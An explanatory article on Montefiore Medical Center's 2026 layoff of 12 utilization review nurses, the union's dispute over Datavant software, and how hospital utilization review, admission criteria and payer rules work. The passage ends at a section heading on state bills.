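# Montefiore hospital's layoff of 12 nurses and the dispute over AI

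## The layoffs and the two accounts of them

In July 2026 Montefiore Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx, New York, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who worked in utilization review, which checks whether a patient's care meets the standards for insurance coverage. The nurses read patients' charts and argued the hospital's case to the insurers and public programs that pay for care. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says that Montefiore replaced them with artificial intelligence (AI) software, that this broke a contract the nurses had won by striking a few months earlier, and that patients may suffer. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

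Twelve jobs are very few for an employer of this size. Montefiore Einstein (2025), the medical center's health system, says it has 10 hospitals and more than 200 outpatient sites. The union NYSNA has about 45,000 members in New York State, according to *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), its press release that made the layoffs public. NYSNA belongs to National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses.

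The software comes from Datavant, a health data company that says it aims to make the world's health data "secure, accessible, and actionable". According to World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), Datavant was formed through a $7 billion merger backed by private equity and says its network connects more than 80,000 health care sites.

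### From the strike to the end of the jobs

On January 12, 2026, after bargaining that began in September, about 15,000 NYSNA nurses went on strike at Montefiore, NewYork-Presbyterian and the Mount Sinai hospitals. They wanted more nurses on the wards, protection from violence at work and no cuts to their health benefits. A week into the strike, a Montefiore spokesperson blamed the deadlock on the union's "reckless and dangerous $3.6 billion demands", according to the Bronx Times' *NURSES STRIKE*.

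Montefiore's nurses ratified a three-year contract on February 11, with 86 percent in favor. Their union, NYSNA, listed its gains in *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026). They included raises of more than 12 percent over the three years, staffing standards that the union can enforce and, well down the list, safeguards against AI "for the first time". NYSNA won such safeguards at all 12 private hospitals where it settled that winter.

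The Montefiore nurses were on strike for about a month, not the 41 days reported in much of the later coverage. They began returning to work on February 14, according to WABC's *More than 10,000 nurses return to work after ratifying agreement* (2026). The 41 days cover the whole strike, from January 12 to February 21, when the last nurses still out, those at NewYork-Presbyterian, ratified their own contract, according to the union's account, NYSNA's *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026). The mistake appeared early, in AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026), which had all 15,000 nurses returning after 41 days and also dated the Montefiore ratification to February 14, three days after the voting ended. Some articles also give the wrong starting date. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) gives January 10, and West Side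 Spirit's *NY-Presbyterian Nurses Ratify Contract Ending Bitter Strike* (2026) gives January 21, though the West Side Spirit also gives the length as 41 days, and a 41-day strike ending on February 21 began on January 12.

The 12 utilization review nurses came back to a changed routine. Their formal title was Care Transitions Clinical Coordinator, according to *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026), an article in the labor magazine Labor Notes. The fullest description of the change comes from Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, the last six in utilization review. She told the news site Prism (2026) that she had to start using a Datavant tool that shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. She and her colleagues thought it was a temporary way to work through the cases that had piled up during the strike,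 but the hospital had them keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal.

At a press conference covered in Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), Shuler said nobody explained the new workflow. The nurses told their union representatives about this, and by her account Montefiore's management did not respond. On May 6, National Nurses Day, a union representative told the nurses that the hospital planned to eliminate all 12 positions, about three weeks before the hospital told them itself. Shuler says the hospital never gave them proper notice.

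In letters dated May 28, Montefiore's human resources department told each nurse that the position would end in 45 days, promised to look for "suitable positions" elsewhere in line with the union contract, and said the medical center was "very sorry it must take this action". The text that the Bronx Times printed contains no reason for the cut and no mention of software. The World Socialist Web Site pointed out that the letters did not guarantee anyone continued employment. Prism's August report described all 12 nurses as laid off and mentioned nobody who had moved to another post.

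Accounts differ on how long after the nurses' return the notices came. The Bronx Times reports "about a month" and TechSpot "around three months". The nurses' return on February 14 was 103 days before May 28, so TechSpot is much closer if the count starts then. The Bronx Times may not be wrong, however, since it seems to count from when the nurses alerted their union, which it does not date. Hughes writes that the nurses learned of their replacement in early July. That cannot be when they learned they were losing their jobs, because the letters were more than a month old by then. It may be when they learned of the contract with Datavant, although NYSNA was already naming the company publicly on July 1.

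That day the union held an online town hall with the affected nurses, and the story reached the press. The 45 days ran out on Sunday, July 12, and the jobs ended.

### What each side says

Neither side disputes that Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing positions or that it uses a Datavant product in the work those nurses did, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

| | NYSNA and the nurses | Montefiore |
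|---|---|---|
| Why the jobs ended | AI-powered software took the nurses' place. | Montefiore denies having replaced workers with Datavant, Prism reported. |
| What the software is | AI, or at least the product of a company that relies heavily on AI. | A "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". |
| The contract | Montefiore broke it by making the change without first meeting the union. | The contract's AI clause may not apply, executives argue, according to Hughes. |
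| Patients | Complicated cases may go unargued, and a patient may never get approval for surgery. | The hospital invests in technology for "the best care and outcomes". |
| Patients' records | They will pass to a company with a history of data breaches and ties to Palantir, a contractor for US immigration enforcement. | The program has no connection to Palantir. |

Montefiore's account rests on very little text. Its only signed statement, from Joe Solmonese, senior vice president for government relations and strategic communications, is two sentences long in the fullest version, published in Norwood News' *NYSNA Allege Montefiore Plans to Replace Some Nurses with AI Systems*. Solmonese wrote that the union's claims were, "as is often the case", inaccurate and misleading, and that the hospital is always investing in new technology for the good of its patients. He did not say which claims were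 inaccurate, so he could be denying that the software is AI, that it replaced anyone, or that the contract forbids what the hospital did. The remarks about paperwork and Palantir came separately, from a spokesperson.

The hospital's reported position on whether the software is AI has varied. Ajita Mathew, a nurse with 20 years at Montefiore, told the Bronx Times in early July that management had said Datavant was not actually AI. A month later, a spokesperson repeated the phrase about a nonclinical program to Prism but did not address whether it uses AI. By December, Hughes reported, executives were saying that they did not know exactly which technology Datavant uses for the work. The July and December accounts are hard to reconcile, because an employer that does not know what the technology is has no basis for saying that it isn't AI. But both accounts are secondhand, one from a nurse on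 the union's side of the dispute and the other from a magazine that supports unions, and Montefiore may have put things more carefully than either suggests.

The World Socialist Web Site reported that Montefiore also would not explain the reorganization, say who would do the work from then on, or discuss its relationship with Datavant. Mathew said the nurses had heard that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the payer, but it was unclear to them whether this meant a nurse or a machine. It is also unclear when the software arrived. The Bronx Times wrote of a "forthcoming technology" when it relayed the spokesperson's comments in July, but Shuler says she had been using the Datavant tool since soon after the strike.

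NYSNA has said far more, but on the central point it is also relying partly on inference. The nurses told the Bronx Times that they were unclear about the hospital's exact plans but believed that AI would do their work. The union's press release stated flatly that Montefiore was planning to replace "real nurses" with AI-powered software, "without evidence" that AI could do the job better. Some coverage then reported the replacement as fact without attributing the claim, including TechSpot's headline and *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), an entry in the catalog of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. AI generated the text of that entry, which the OECD warns does not represent its official views, and the entry offers no evidence beyond the union's claim.

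The local press was more careful. The Bronx Times attributed the claim to the union in its headline, though it misreported Datavant's $900,000 settlement over a data breach as $900 million. Norwood News wrote "alleged" throughout. The paper discloses at the foot of its page that a nonprofit affiliate of Montefiore founded it in 1988.

The World Socialist Web Site, published by a Trotskyist organization, gives a further account that is hostile to both parties. It accepts that AI is displacing the nurses but puts much of the blame on NYSNA. It argues that the union sold out the strike and that the layoffs prove the celebrated safeguards contain "no meaningful measures". The site is openly partisan, but its facts about the letters agree with those in the Bronx Times, including the date and the 45 days.

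### The nurses' demands and the political response

In the union's July 1 release, Shuler demanded that Montefiore stop the layoffs, have a licensed nurse carry out the final review of each case, use AI to support nurses rather than replace them, and meet with the people who do the work. Only the first demand would require the hospital to reverse a decision. The others would let it keep the software as long as a nurse had final say over the output. According to TechSpot, Shuler also told the Guardian that the nurses were "not against technology" but objected to "new tech without evidence".

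Bronx politicians immediately sided with the nurses. Shirley Aldebol, who chairs the City Council's labor committee, had joined the picket lines in the winter. She urged Montefiore to halt the layoffs, stop the "45-day displacement clock" and honor the contract by discussing any plan to bring in AI. State Senator Nathalia Fernandez and Assembly Members Jeffrey Dinowitz, Karines Reyes and Amanda Septimo joined the online event, and Assembly Member George Alvarez sent a statement accusing such hospitals of choosing "profits over patients".

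They objected for different reasons. Fernandez asked for transparency and "real engagement" with workers, which Montefiore could in principle have offered and still laid off the nurses. Septimo argued that software cannot replace compassion and medical judgment. Dinowitz said he was not opposed to technology in health care in general, but he worried about precedent. If Montefiore got away with this for 12 nurses, he told the press conference, it would do the same "over and over again in every possible area". None of them promised a hearing or a bill in the remarks that NYSNA and the local papers printed. They applied public pressure with 11 days left before the layoffs, but it did not stop them.

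Groups with much wider aims then took up the case. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026), an article on the New Jersey news site NJTODAY.NET, described plans for protests at hospitals and clinics across the United States on the Friday before Labor Day, starting at noon outside a Kaiser hospital in San Francisco. Several New Jersey groups intended to join a protest at Montefiore. The organizers wanted to end the unchecked spread of AI in patient care, but they also wanted a single-payer system, in which one public insurer covers everybody, and an end to the firing of health workers, many of them Haitian, who hold temporary protection from deportation. The initial endorsers were mostly single-payer campaigns and small left-wing labor groups. NYSNA was not among them, and the organizers' notice appealed to "the Nurses Union" to stand with the affected workers.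 The planned day of action is therefore weak evidence of what NYSNA or the 12 nurses were asking for.

By September 2, NYSNA had filed a class-action grievance, a formal complaint on behalf of the whole group that the employer had broken the union contract. It alleges that Montefiore's management failed to consult the union before sending the layoff notices. In December, five months after the jobs ended, Hughes described the grievance as an ongoing test of the new AI clause.

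## How utilization review works in a hospital

Hospitals in the United States usually treat patients first and are paid afterwards, mostly by private insurers and two public programs, Medicare (mainly for people aged 65 and over) and Medicaid (for people with low incomes). These payers cover only care they consider medically necessary, which they judge mainly from the patient's chart. If the chart does not show why a patient needed a hospital bed, the hospital may lose some or all of the payment for care already given. Federal rules also require a hospital to have a review plan and a review committee for its Medicare and Medicaid patients (FindLaw, 2025).

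Hospitals also have their own reason to watch how long patients stay. Medicare sets its payment for an inpatient stay in advance, based on the patient's diagnoses, procedures and severity of illness, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the program. An extra day therefore usually adds to the hospital's costs but not to its revenue.

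### Reviews before, during and after the stay

A payer can review the same care at three points. Prior authorization is approval before the care is given, such as before a planned operation. Concurrent review happens during the hospital stay, when the payer checks whether the patient still needs to be there. After discharge, the payer can review the bill and records and refuse to pay for care the patient has already received.

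*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term utilization review for what insurers do at all three points, increasingly with AI. But hospitals have utilization reviewers too, and the 12 Montefiore nurses were among them. The hospital's reviewers check a stay before the payer does, fix what they can, and then argue for payment, while the payer's reviewers decide whether to pay. Both may be nurses using the same criteria, but the payer's nurse often has only the records the hospital sent.

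The hospital has the most to gain from concurrent review because it can still act on the result, for instance by arranging a discharge or moving the patient to a more suitable place. Reviews after the fact tend to find more unjustified care, but usually because the information that would have justified it is missing, according to *Determining appropriateness for rehabilitation or other subacute care*. Tuan, the medical director of utilization review at University of Utah Health, reports in *Dissecting Utilization Review* that contesting a denial during the stay is much more effective than writing an appeal letter after discharge. This is one hospital's experience, but it is plausible because the treating doctor is easy to reach during the stay and can still add to the chart.

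Recent federal rules have strengthened the hospital's position during a patient's stay, at least with Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage. CMS's *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) extends the right to appeal to decisions a plan makes while the patient is still receiving care. A plan that has approved an inpatient admission can reopen the decision only for obvious error or fraud.

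### Reading the chart and applying the criteria

In utilization review, the hospital finds facts in the patient's chart, compares them with written criteria, decides what the facts mean when the criteria do not settle the matter, and tries to persuade the payer to agree.

Review starts with the patient's chart, most often within 24 hours of admission, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *Utilization Review FAQ*. The nurse looks for why the patient came in, how sick they are, and what treatment the doctors have ordered. This is mostly finding information, with some judgment about which facts matter. Tuan's nurses also ask whether the patient is in the right setting and whether anything is delaying discharge. Sometimes a hospital admits someone who doesn't medically need a bed but has nobody at home to look after them, and the reviewers help case managers find somewhere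 better. Utah has 16 review nurses, about 10 of whom cover the whole hospital on any given day.

Starting a review late can cost a hospital money. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Partnering With the Hospital* describes a 385-bed hospital in California where emergency room nurses often had not finished the first check when the doctor wrote the admission order. The order then conflicted with a central review team's findings later that day, which led to more work for the hospital's physician advisers and more denials.

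The next step is to match the patient's case against a set of criteria. Hospitals and payers mostly use two commercial sets, InterQual and MCG, which ICD10monitor's *InterQual v. MCG vs. the Deep Blue Sea* calls national standards. *Determining level of care appropriateness in the patient journey* explains how InterQual worked under an earlier owner. Its criteria for adults were grouped by body system. To qualify for admission, a patient had to meet criteria for both severity of illness and intensity of service, meaning the treatment the patient was getting. To qualify for a longer stay, the patient had to meet only the criteria for intensity of service. A patient who was as sick as the day before could therefore stop qualifying because the doctor had cut back the treatment.

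Most large private payers use MCG's guidelines, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for doctors who work in hospitals. The guidelines change every year. In the version the publication described, around 2020, a patient with pneumonia qualified for inpatient admission with a documented low oxygen level, a failed course of treatment outside the hospital, or a high enough score on a severity scale. A patient with a first episode of heart failure also qualified, while one with long-standing heart failure would have had to qualify on other grounds.

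Criteria like these are easy to apply when they involve a number in the chart, but many patients do not fit them. Tuan estimates that 20 to 30 percent fit InterQual poorly. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12 Montefiore nurses, told the Bronx Times that most of her department's cases "are complex and don't fit a template". Both are estimates by people who do the work, with no count to support them. Both could be right, since Montefiore's patients may be more complicated than Utah's. Nurses may also be more likely to remember the cases that took up most of their time.

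When a patient does not meet the criteria, most hospitals and payers have a nurse or doctor reread the record for evidence that supports the admission, which is mainly a matter of judgment. ACEP warns that some patients need inpatient care even though they do not meet the criteria, and that payers sometimes refuse to pay for patients who do meet them because they find the documentation too weak. *Do discharge delays explain longer stays at veterans health administration hospitals?* reports that trained nurses in the federal Veterans Health Administration's hospitals check continued stays against InterQual. A day counts as avoidable only if the patient does not meet the criteria and the nurse finds that the patient could receive the care in a less intensive setting, such as home or a nursing facility.

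In Alexander v. Azar, a federal judge in Connecticut found that overreliance on InterQual and MCG was a basis for giving the right to appeal to certain patients who had been in the hospital under observation, ICD10monitor reported.

### Inpatient or observation

Observation is hospital care for patients who may not need a full admission. They may spend the night in an ordinary hospital bed, but they are billed as outpatients. The Hospitalist notes that hospitals often receive less for an outpatient stay than for an inpatient one, even when the care uses similar resources.

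For Medicare, the choice depends mainly on the two-midnight rule, which took effect in October 2013. Medicare generally pays for an inpatient stay if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care across two midnights and the medical record supports that expectation. Since 2016 it can also pay for shorter inpatient stays case by case. Private payers generally use MCG, InterQual or their own criteria instead. RACmonitor's *Understanding the Finer Points of the Two-Midnight Rule* stresses that the rule now covers Medicare Advantage plans too, so The Hospitalist's article is out of date in saying that those plans may use the same criteria as private payers. The RACmonitor article also stresses that after a second midnight, the only remaining question is whether the patient needs to be in the hospital at all. RACmonitor's *All or Nothing* argues that a Medicare observation stay of three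 days should therefore not exist.

Counting midnights is a matching task, but the rule depends on what a doctor could reasonably expect at admission, which takes judgment to assess. A patient who recovers unexpectedly fast and leaves after one night can still count as an inpatient if the record shows why the doctor expected a longer stay.

The choice between inpatient and observation status also affects what the patient pays. Medicare covers care in a skilled nursing facility only after three days as an inpatient, and observation days do not count toward the three. Patients under observation also generally pay 20 percent of the cost, according to MDedge's *Medicare's two-midnight rule*. However, an inpatient stay can cost the patient more out of pocket. The American College of Physician Advisors' newsletter *News to Note* (2026) suggests that one insurer persuaded a patient to withdraw an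 appeal over inpatient status, perhaps by explaining that the patient would owe more as an inpatient.

If the hospital's own reviewers think a Medicare inpatient should have been under observation, they can change the status only before discharge and only if the doctor agrees. Some hospitals have automated a reminder to review the status before the patient leaves. *Quality improvement project to reduce medicare 1-day write-offs* describes an alert that appears when a doctor orders the discharge of a Medicare inpatient who has stayed less than two midnights. It prompts the doctor to talk to the review nurse, who also gets an alert, but people still decide what to do.

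### Sending the records and answering the payer

The hospital then has to show the payer its evidence. A nurse selects notes, test results and orders (called "clinicals" in the trade) from the chart and sends them. This is retrieval, but choosing what to include can take judgment, because a few pages may give the payer a misleading picture of a long chart. Montefiore's nurses had heard that "someone" would now do this step by clicking on the chart.

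How often a hospital sends records to an insurer can matter as much as which records it sends. ACPA advises hospitals dealing with the insurer Aetna to consider "bombarding them with clinical information every single day". ACPA reasons that Aetna probably checks its criteria on the first day and has no way of knowing what doctors find on the second and third. Software could send these daily updates at least as reliably as a busy nurse.

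The payer may approve the stay, deny it, or ask for more information. The World Socialist Web Site lists finding missing information and answering insurers' questions among the tasks of utilization review nurses. If the payer wants a missing test result, the nurse can look it up, but if it asks why the patient cannot go home, the nurse has to judge what the chart shows and persuade the payer's reviewer.

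Denials are similarly divided into technical and clinical ones. A technical denial results from a problem such as a missing authorization or a mistake in the patient's details. In a clinical denial, the payer disputes whether the care or the length of the stay was medically necessary. In a 2017 survey that The Hospitalist cites, half of first denials were for technical or demographic errors and a fifth were about medical necessity. Better paperwork could prevent many of the technical denials, whether people or software do it.

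### The physician adviser, the call and the appeal

Difficult cases go to a physician adviser, a doctor the hospital employs or hires to give a second opinion on medical necessity and help fight denials. Advisers check whether the chart supports the stay and ask the treating doctor for more information if it does not. They generally do not criticize the treatment. According to another article in The Hospitalist, disagreements over a patient's status most often arise because the notes do not reflect how sick the patient is or what care the patient is getting. If the treating doctor still disagrees with the adviser, two doctors from the hospital's review committee review the case, and the status that gets two votes stands.

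If the payer refuses to cover the care, the hospital can ask for a "peer-to-peer" call between doctors. *Insurance denials* (Fairchild, Duncan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on intensive care for newborns, describes how a hospital's billing staff often request the call so that the doctor who ordered the care can explain to the insurer's doctor why it is needed. A physician adviser may take the call instead. Tuan's review nurses arrange such calls and can also send the payer a request to reconsider.

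A doctor makes the call, and its purpose is to persuade. A hospital without review nurses would still have doctors to do this, but it would need another way to identify cases worth a call and get the facts ready in time.

The last resort is a written appeal. It combines all four kinds of task, since the writer has to find evidence in the records, match it to the payer's criteria, explain any gaps and argue the case. Appeals take time and money, so a hospital has to decide which denials are worth contesting.

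### An invented case: heart failure and kidney disease

The patient, insurer and criterion in the following example are invented, but the insurer's payment policy is modeled on Aetna's. Under that policy, as ACPA describes it, Aetna approves inpatient stays for its Medicare Advantage members but pays less than the full inpatient rate unless the stay lasts at least five days or meets MCG's inpatient criteria. CMS has reviewed the policy and does not object, because the patient keeps the rights of an inpatient and the hospital and insurer set the rate by contract.

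A 79-year-old woman with long-standing heart failure and kidney disease arrives on Monday, short of breath and with swollen legs. The doctor orders oxygen and an intravenous diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, twice a day, and expects her to stay at least two midnights. A review nurse finds these facts in the chart (retrieval), checks them against the two-midnight rule (matching) and sends the insurer the admission note, test results and orders. The insurer approves her as an inpatient but does not yet decide the payment rate. The insurer's criterion for the full rate, invented for this example, is that a patient with heart failure still needs two intravenous doses a day on the third day.

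On Tuesday evening a blood test shows that her kidneys are getting worse, and the doctor cuts the diuretic to one dose a day. On Wednesday, day three, she misses the criterion by one dose. The hospital sends the insurer her current medication, her latest vital signs and the doctor's short daily note. The insurer's nurse asks why she still needs a hospital bed when she is on half the treatment and has a normal oxygen level.

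The question is fair because those pages look like a recovery, but the rest of the chart shows something different.

| In Wednesday's update | Elsewhere in the chart | What a reviewer can tell the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| One dose of diuretic instead of two | The doctor's note from Tuesday evening on her kidneys | The doctor cut the dose because she was getting worse in one respect, not because she was better. |
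| Normal oxygen level at rest | A physical therapist's note that it fell to 86 percent when she walked | She could not yet manage safely at home. |
| Steady blood pressure | A weight record showing her 3 kilograms above her usual weight | She still had fluid to lose, and losing it too fast could harm her kidneys. |

Good software might retrieve the three entries. Noticing that the patient is one dose short is a matching task. Someone also has to judge that a smaller dose can be a reason for her to stay in the hospital, and then persuade the insurer, whose criterion treats a smaller dose as a sign that she is less sick.

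The nurse sends the extra pages and takes the case to the physician adviser. On Thursday the adviser calls the insurer's doctor and argues that the patient has now spent two medically necessary midnights in the hospital, which according to ACPA meets MCG's criteria. The insurer's doctor could reply that the second night was unnecessary because the dose had already come down, which would bring the discussion back to why her own doctor reduced it. The patient's kidneys have recovered by Thursday afternoon, and she goes home with diuretic pills.

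Medicare's rates give an idea of the money involved. For fiscal year 2026, the base payment for an inpatient stay was $6,752.61 for operating costs plus $524.15 for capital costs, according to the Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*. Medicare multiplies the base by a weight for the type of case. The payments below are calculated from the heart failure weights listed by the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services, before adjustments for local wages and other factors.

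| Heart failure | Weight | Average stay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a major complication | 1.2838 | 5.0 days | $9,342 |
| With a lesser complication | 0.8490 | 3.7 days | $6,178 |
| With neither | 0.5660 | 2.5 days | $4,119 |

If her kidney disease counts as a lesser complication and her insurer pays the same as Medicare, the full rate is $6,178. Hospitals and insurers negotiate the lower rate. If it were half the full rate, the hospital would receive $3,089 less if the insurer rejected its explanation of one missing dose. If it were three quarters, the difference would be $1,544. Such disputes could be common under a policy like this, because the average patient in her group goes home before the fifth day. If she had stayed until Friday because she still needed care, the insurer would have owed the full rate without dispute.

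If the insurer's doctor agrees on Thursday, the hospital receives $6,178. If not, it receives the lower amount and can dispute the rest in writing, using the same three entries from the chart. She was an inpatient either way, so the dispute affects only what the hospital is paid for her stay, not her right to inpatient coverage.

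## Whether the work is clinical or paperwork

Montefiore calls the Datavant software "nonclinical", and the nurses say their work takes clinical judgment. Both could be right, because the software and the job are different things, and the claims conflict only if the hospital uses the software to do the whole job. Neither side has explained what it means by "clinical", which has more than one meaning.

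### Three meanings of "clinical"

In the narrowest sense, clinical work is hands-on work with patients, such as examining them or giving them medicine. More broadly, work is clinical if it takes a nurse's or doctor's knowledge to do it well, even at a desk. People also call work clinical when it determines what care a patient gets. Whether each of the four kinds of task in utilization review counts as clinical depends on which sense is used.

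| Task | Hands-on work with patients? | Takes clinical knowledge? | Decides on care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in the chart and sending them | No | Sometimes, to choose the pages that matter | No |
| Matching the facts to written criteria | No | Little, if the criterion is a number | No |
| Judging a case that the criteria do not settle | No | Yes | Not directly, but it can affect how long a patient stays |
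| Persuading the payer | No | Yes | No, but it can affect whether the payer covers the care |

If "clinical" means hands-on, Montefiore could call the entire job nonclinical, since a nurse can do all of it without meeting the patient. If it means using clinical knowledge, at least half of the job is clinical. The treating doctor decides on care, and the payer decides on coverage. That distinction matters less to a patient waiting for an operation than to one already in a hospital bed, because the waiting patient may never have the operation if the payer refuses.

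The nurses' side has used all three meanings. Marilyn Shuler told the Bronx Times that a machine could not replace "the experience and clinical judgment we have", which is a claim about knowledge. She also warned of AI becoming "the only basis for these decisions", although the hospital's reviewers do not make the final decision on coverage. NYSNA's president, Nancy Hagans, said AI should never replace "real human caring from a nurse", Prism reported. Her argument is the weakest one for keeping these 12 jobs, because they involve reviewing charts rather than bedside care.

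Montefiore's statements aren't entirely consistent either. Its spokesperson described the program as help with paperwork, while Joe Solmonese defended the hospital's investment in technology as a way to get the best outcomes for patients. Even a nonclinical program can affect patients, because software that improves outcomes by handling paperwork well could also worsen them by handling it badly.

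### Cases that "don't fit a template"

Shuler said most of her department's cases "don't fit a template," which suggests that much of the job lies in the last two rows of the table. She told the Bronx Times that many Bronx patients have complex needs that affect both their care and their coverage. If Shuler is right, a program that only finds and sends records leaves most of the skilled work to someone else. Her colleague Ajita Mathew complained that the hospital had "reduced" the department's work "to a click."

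A medication change can make an easy task hard, as the halved diuretic dose did in the invented heart failure case. Someone without clinical knowledge could copy the new dose from the chart but would not recognize it as a possible sign of trouble.

Discharge planning comes closest to deciding on care. The nurses' title, Care Transitions Clinical Coordinator, suggests they had some part in it, though published descriptions of their job mostly concern work with insurers. A reviewer who finds that a patient no longer meets the criteria may need to know whether anyone at home can help. Mello and colleagues warn that electronic records often lack information on patients' social support. They list this as a weakness of insurers' AI tools, but it would limit any software that only reads the chart. A nurse who notices the gap can call the ward and ask.

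None of this proves that only a nurse can do the work. Software may also be able to apply clinical knowledge, and a busy nurse can miss a blood test. The nurses have to show both that the work takes clinical judgment and that the software lacks it.

### What clerks and software do at other hospitals

Some hospitals already give parts of this work to people who are not nurses. Mello and colleagues, who assessed AI tools at Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, report that administrative staff there prepare requests for insurance coverage. They found that some of these staff had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and of its weaknesses. Administrative staff can evidently do the job, but some may struggle to catch the software's mistakes.

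Other hospitals are automating the work. *Optum Launches AI Platform to Erase Prior Auth Friction* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product from the health services company Optum that finds data in the patient's record, matches it to the payer's rules and submits the request. Allina Health, a large hospital system in the Midwest, is one of the first to use it. In early use, the product reportedly cut manual steps by 45 percent, which means people still did more than half of them. Payers reportedly approved 96 percent of requests on the first try, but the article does not give the approval rate without the product. Mello and colleagues note that payers approve most prior authorization requests anyway, so the improvement may be smaller than 96 percent suggests.

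Humata Health supplies the software in Optum's product. Tufts Medicine and the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts are also using Humata to automate prior authorization, according to *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and NEHEN* (Pennic, 2026). These examples are only partly comparable to Montefiore because concurrent review, unlike prior authorization, involves following a patient whose condition can change every day.

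A product from R1, a hospital billing company, is closer to what the 12 nurses did. *R1 Unveils Phare Utilization Management on Phare OS* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as using AI to evaluate every hospital case in real time and reduce denials over medical necessity. "Nonclinical" would be a poor description of such software, because judging medical necessity often takes clinical knowledge. Shuler and Mathew have described a more limited tool at Montefiore, which makes it faster to select records and send them to payers. If the Datavant tool does nothing else, the hospital's description of it is fair, but that description doesn't explain who now handles the cases that need judgment.

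### What the rules require of hospitals

None of the main rules on utilization review requires a nurse to prepare what a hospital sends to a payer. The rules mostly govern who may refuse care or coverage, and most apply to insurers.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who must make the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hospital condition (42 CFR 482.30) | Hospitals, for Medicare and Medicaid patients | One or two members of the hospital's review committee, to find a stay unnecessary |
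| New York's Article 49 | Insurers and companies that review care for them | A "clinical peer reviewer", usually a doctor, to deny coverage |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Medicare Advantage plans | A doctor or other qualified health professional, to deny coverage |
| California's SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers in California | A licensed doctor or other competent licensed professional, to decide medical necessity |

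The federal condition, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a committee with at least two doctors. The list of other practitioners who may serve includes dentists, podiatrists and clinical psychologists, but not registered nurses. Before the committee finds that a stay is not medically necessary, it must consult the doctor treating the patient. One member can make the finding if that doctor agrees or offers no view; otherwise, two members must make it. The committee then has two days to notify the patient, the doctor and the hospital in writing.

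These safeguards apply when a hospital's own committee concludes that a patient does not need to be there, but not when the hospital wants to keep the patient and has to convince a payer. The condition also requires less reviewing than many hospitals do. A hospital can review a sample of admissions, and if Medicare pays it a fixed amount per stay, it has to check the length of only exceptionally long stays.

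A separate set of Medicaid rules comes slightly closer to requiring nurses. According to eCFR, the federal government's online regulations, the rules call for a committee of at least two physicians "assisted by other professional personnel", who could be nurses but don't have to be. Hospitals follow these rules instead of the general condition only in states where CMS has found the state's Medicaid procedures superior and made them mandatory, according to the official edition from the government's printer, GPO (2020).

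New York's definition of nursing does not clearly help the nurses either. The New York State Senate's *§ 6902. Definition of practice of nursing* (2024) defines a registered nurse's practice as "diagnosing and treating human responses to actual or potential health problems", with examples such as health teaching, counseling and supportive care. The Senate's *§ 6901. Definitions* (2014) defines diagnosing as identifying the signs and symptoms that matter for managing a patient's nursing care. A utilization reviewer also looks for signs and symptoms, but to justify a hospital stay to a payer. The definition therefore probably does not reserve the work for nurses, even though a nurse's training is useful for it.

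The union could reply that the examples in the definition are not a complete list. It could also point to the New York State Education Department's *practice information for nursing*, which states that payers "do not define the legal scope of practice of nurses". An insurer's willingness to accept records from a clerk or a program therefore does not prove that selecting them falls outside nursing.

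### What the rules require of insurers

New York's Article 49 divides insurers' reviews among three groups. Administrative staff may do only intake screening, data collection and "non-clinical review functions", and a licensed health professional must supervise them. Trained health professionals, including nurses, may carry out reviews, but only a clinical peer reviewer may deny coverage. The Public Health Law version is on FindLaw, and the Insurance Law has the same three groups for insurers that version does not cover.

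The law uses almost the same word as Montefiore's spokesperson and treats collecting data as work that doesn't need a nurse, which favors the hospital. But it also requires a licensed professional to supervise the people who collect it, a weaker form of the nurses' demand that a licensed nurse do the final review of each case.

However, Article 49 probably does not apply to Montefiore's own reviewers. Its definition of utilization review is broad enough to include what they do, but the New York State Senate's *§ 4900. Definitions* (2024) exempts "a hospital's internal quality assurance program" unless it is associated with a "health care financing mechanism". The union could argue that a department that gets the hospital paid is not mainly about quality, or that it is part of such a mechanism, though "health care financing mechanism" more naturally refers to hospitals that also act as insurers.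 Even if the union won this argument, Article 49 would allow a supervised clerk to collect the records.

The law gives hospitals a reason to send good records quickly, because an insurer has one business day to decide on a longer stay, starting only when it has the necessary information. If the insurer denies coverage without trying to discuss the case with the provider who recommended the care, that provider can ask for a reconsideration and take part in it. The provider will usually be the treating doctor, so this right doesn't depend on the hospital having review nurses.

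Medicare Advantage plans have to follow federal rules instead. In February 2024 guidance, CMS told the plans that they could use algorithms to help with coverage decisions but had to consider each patient's circumstances. They could not deny an admission or move a patient to observation based on AI alone. Mello and colleagues point out that the federal standards do not require plans to have a process for making sure they comply. They also worry that a human reviewer who reads an AI-generated summary may be inclined to accept its conclusion.

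California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. It prohibits insurers from letting AI tools deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. It does not restrict the software a hospital uses to argue for coverage.

### Bills in New York and other states

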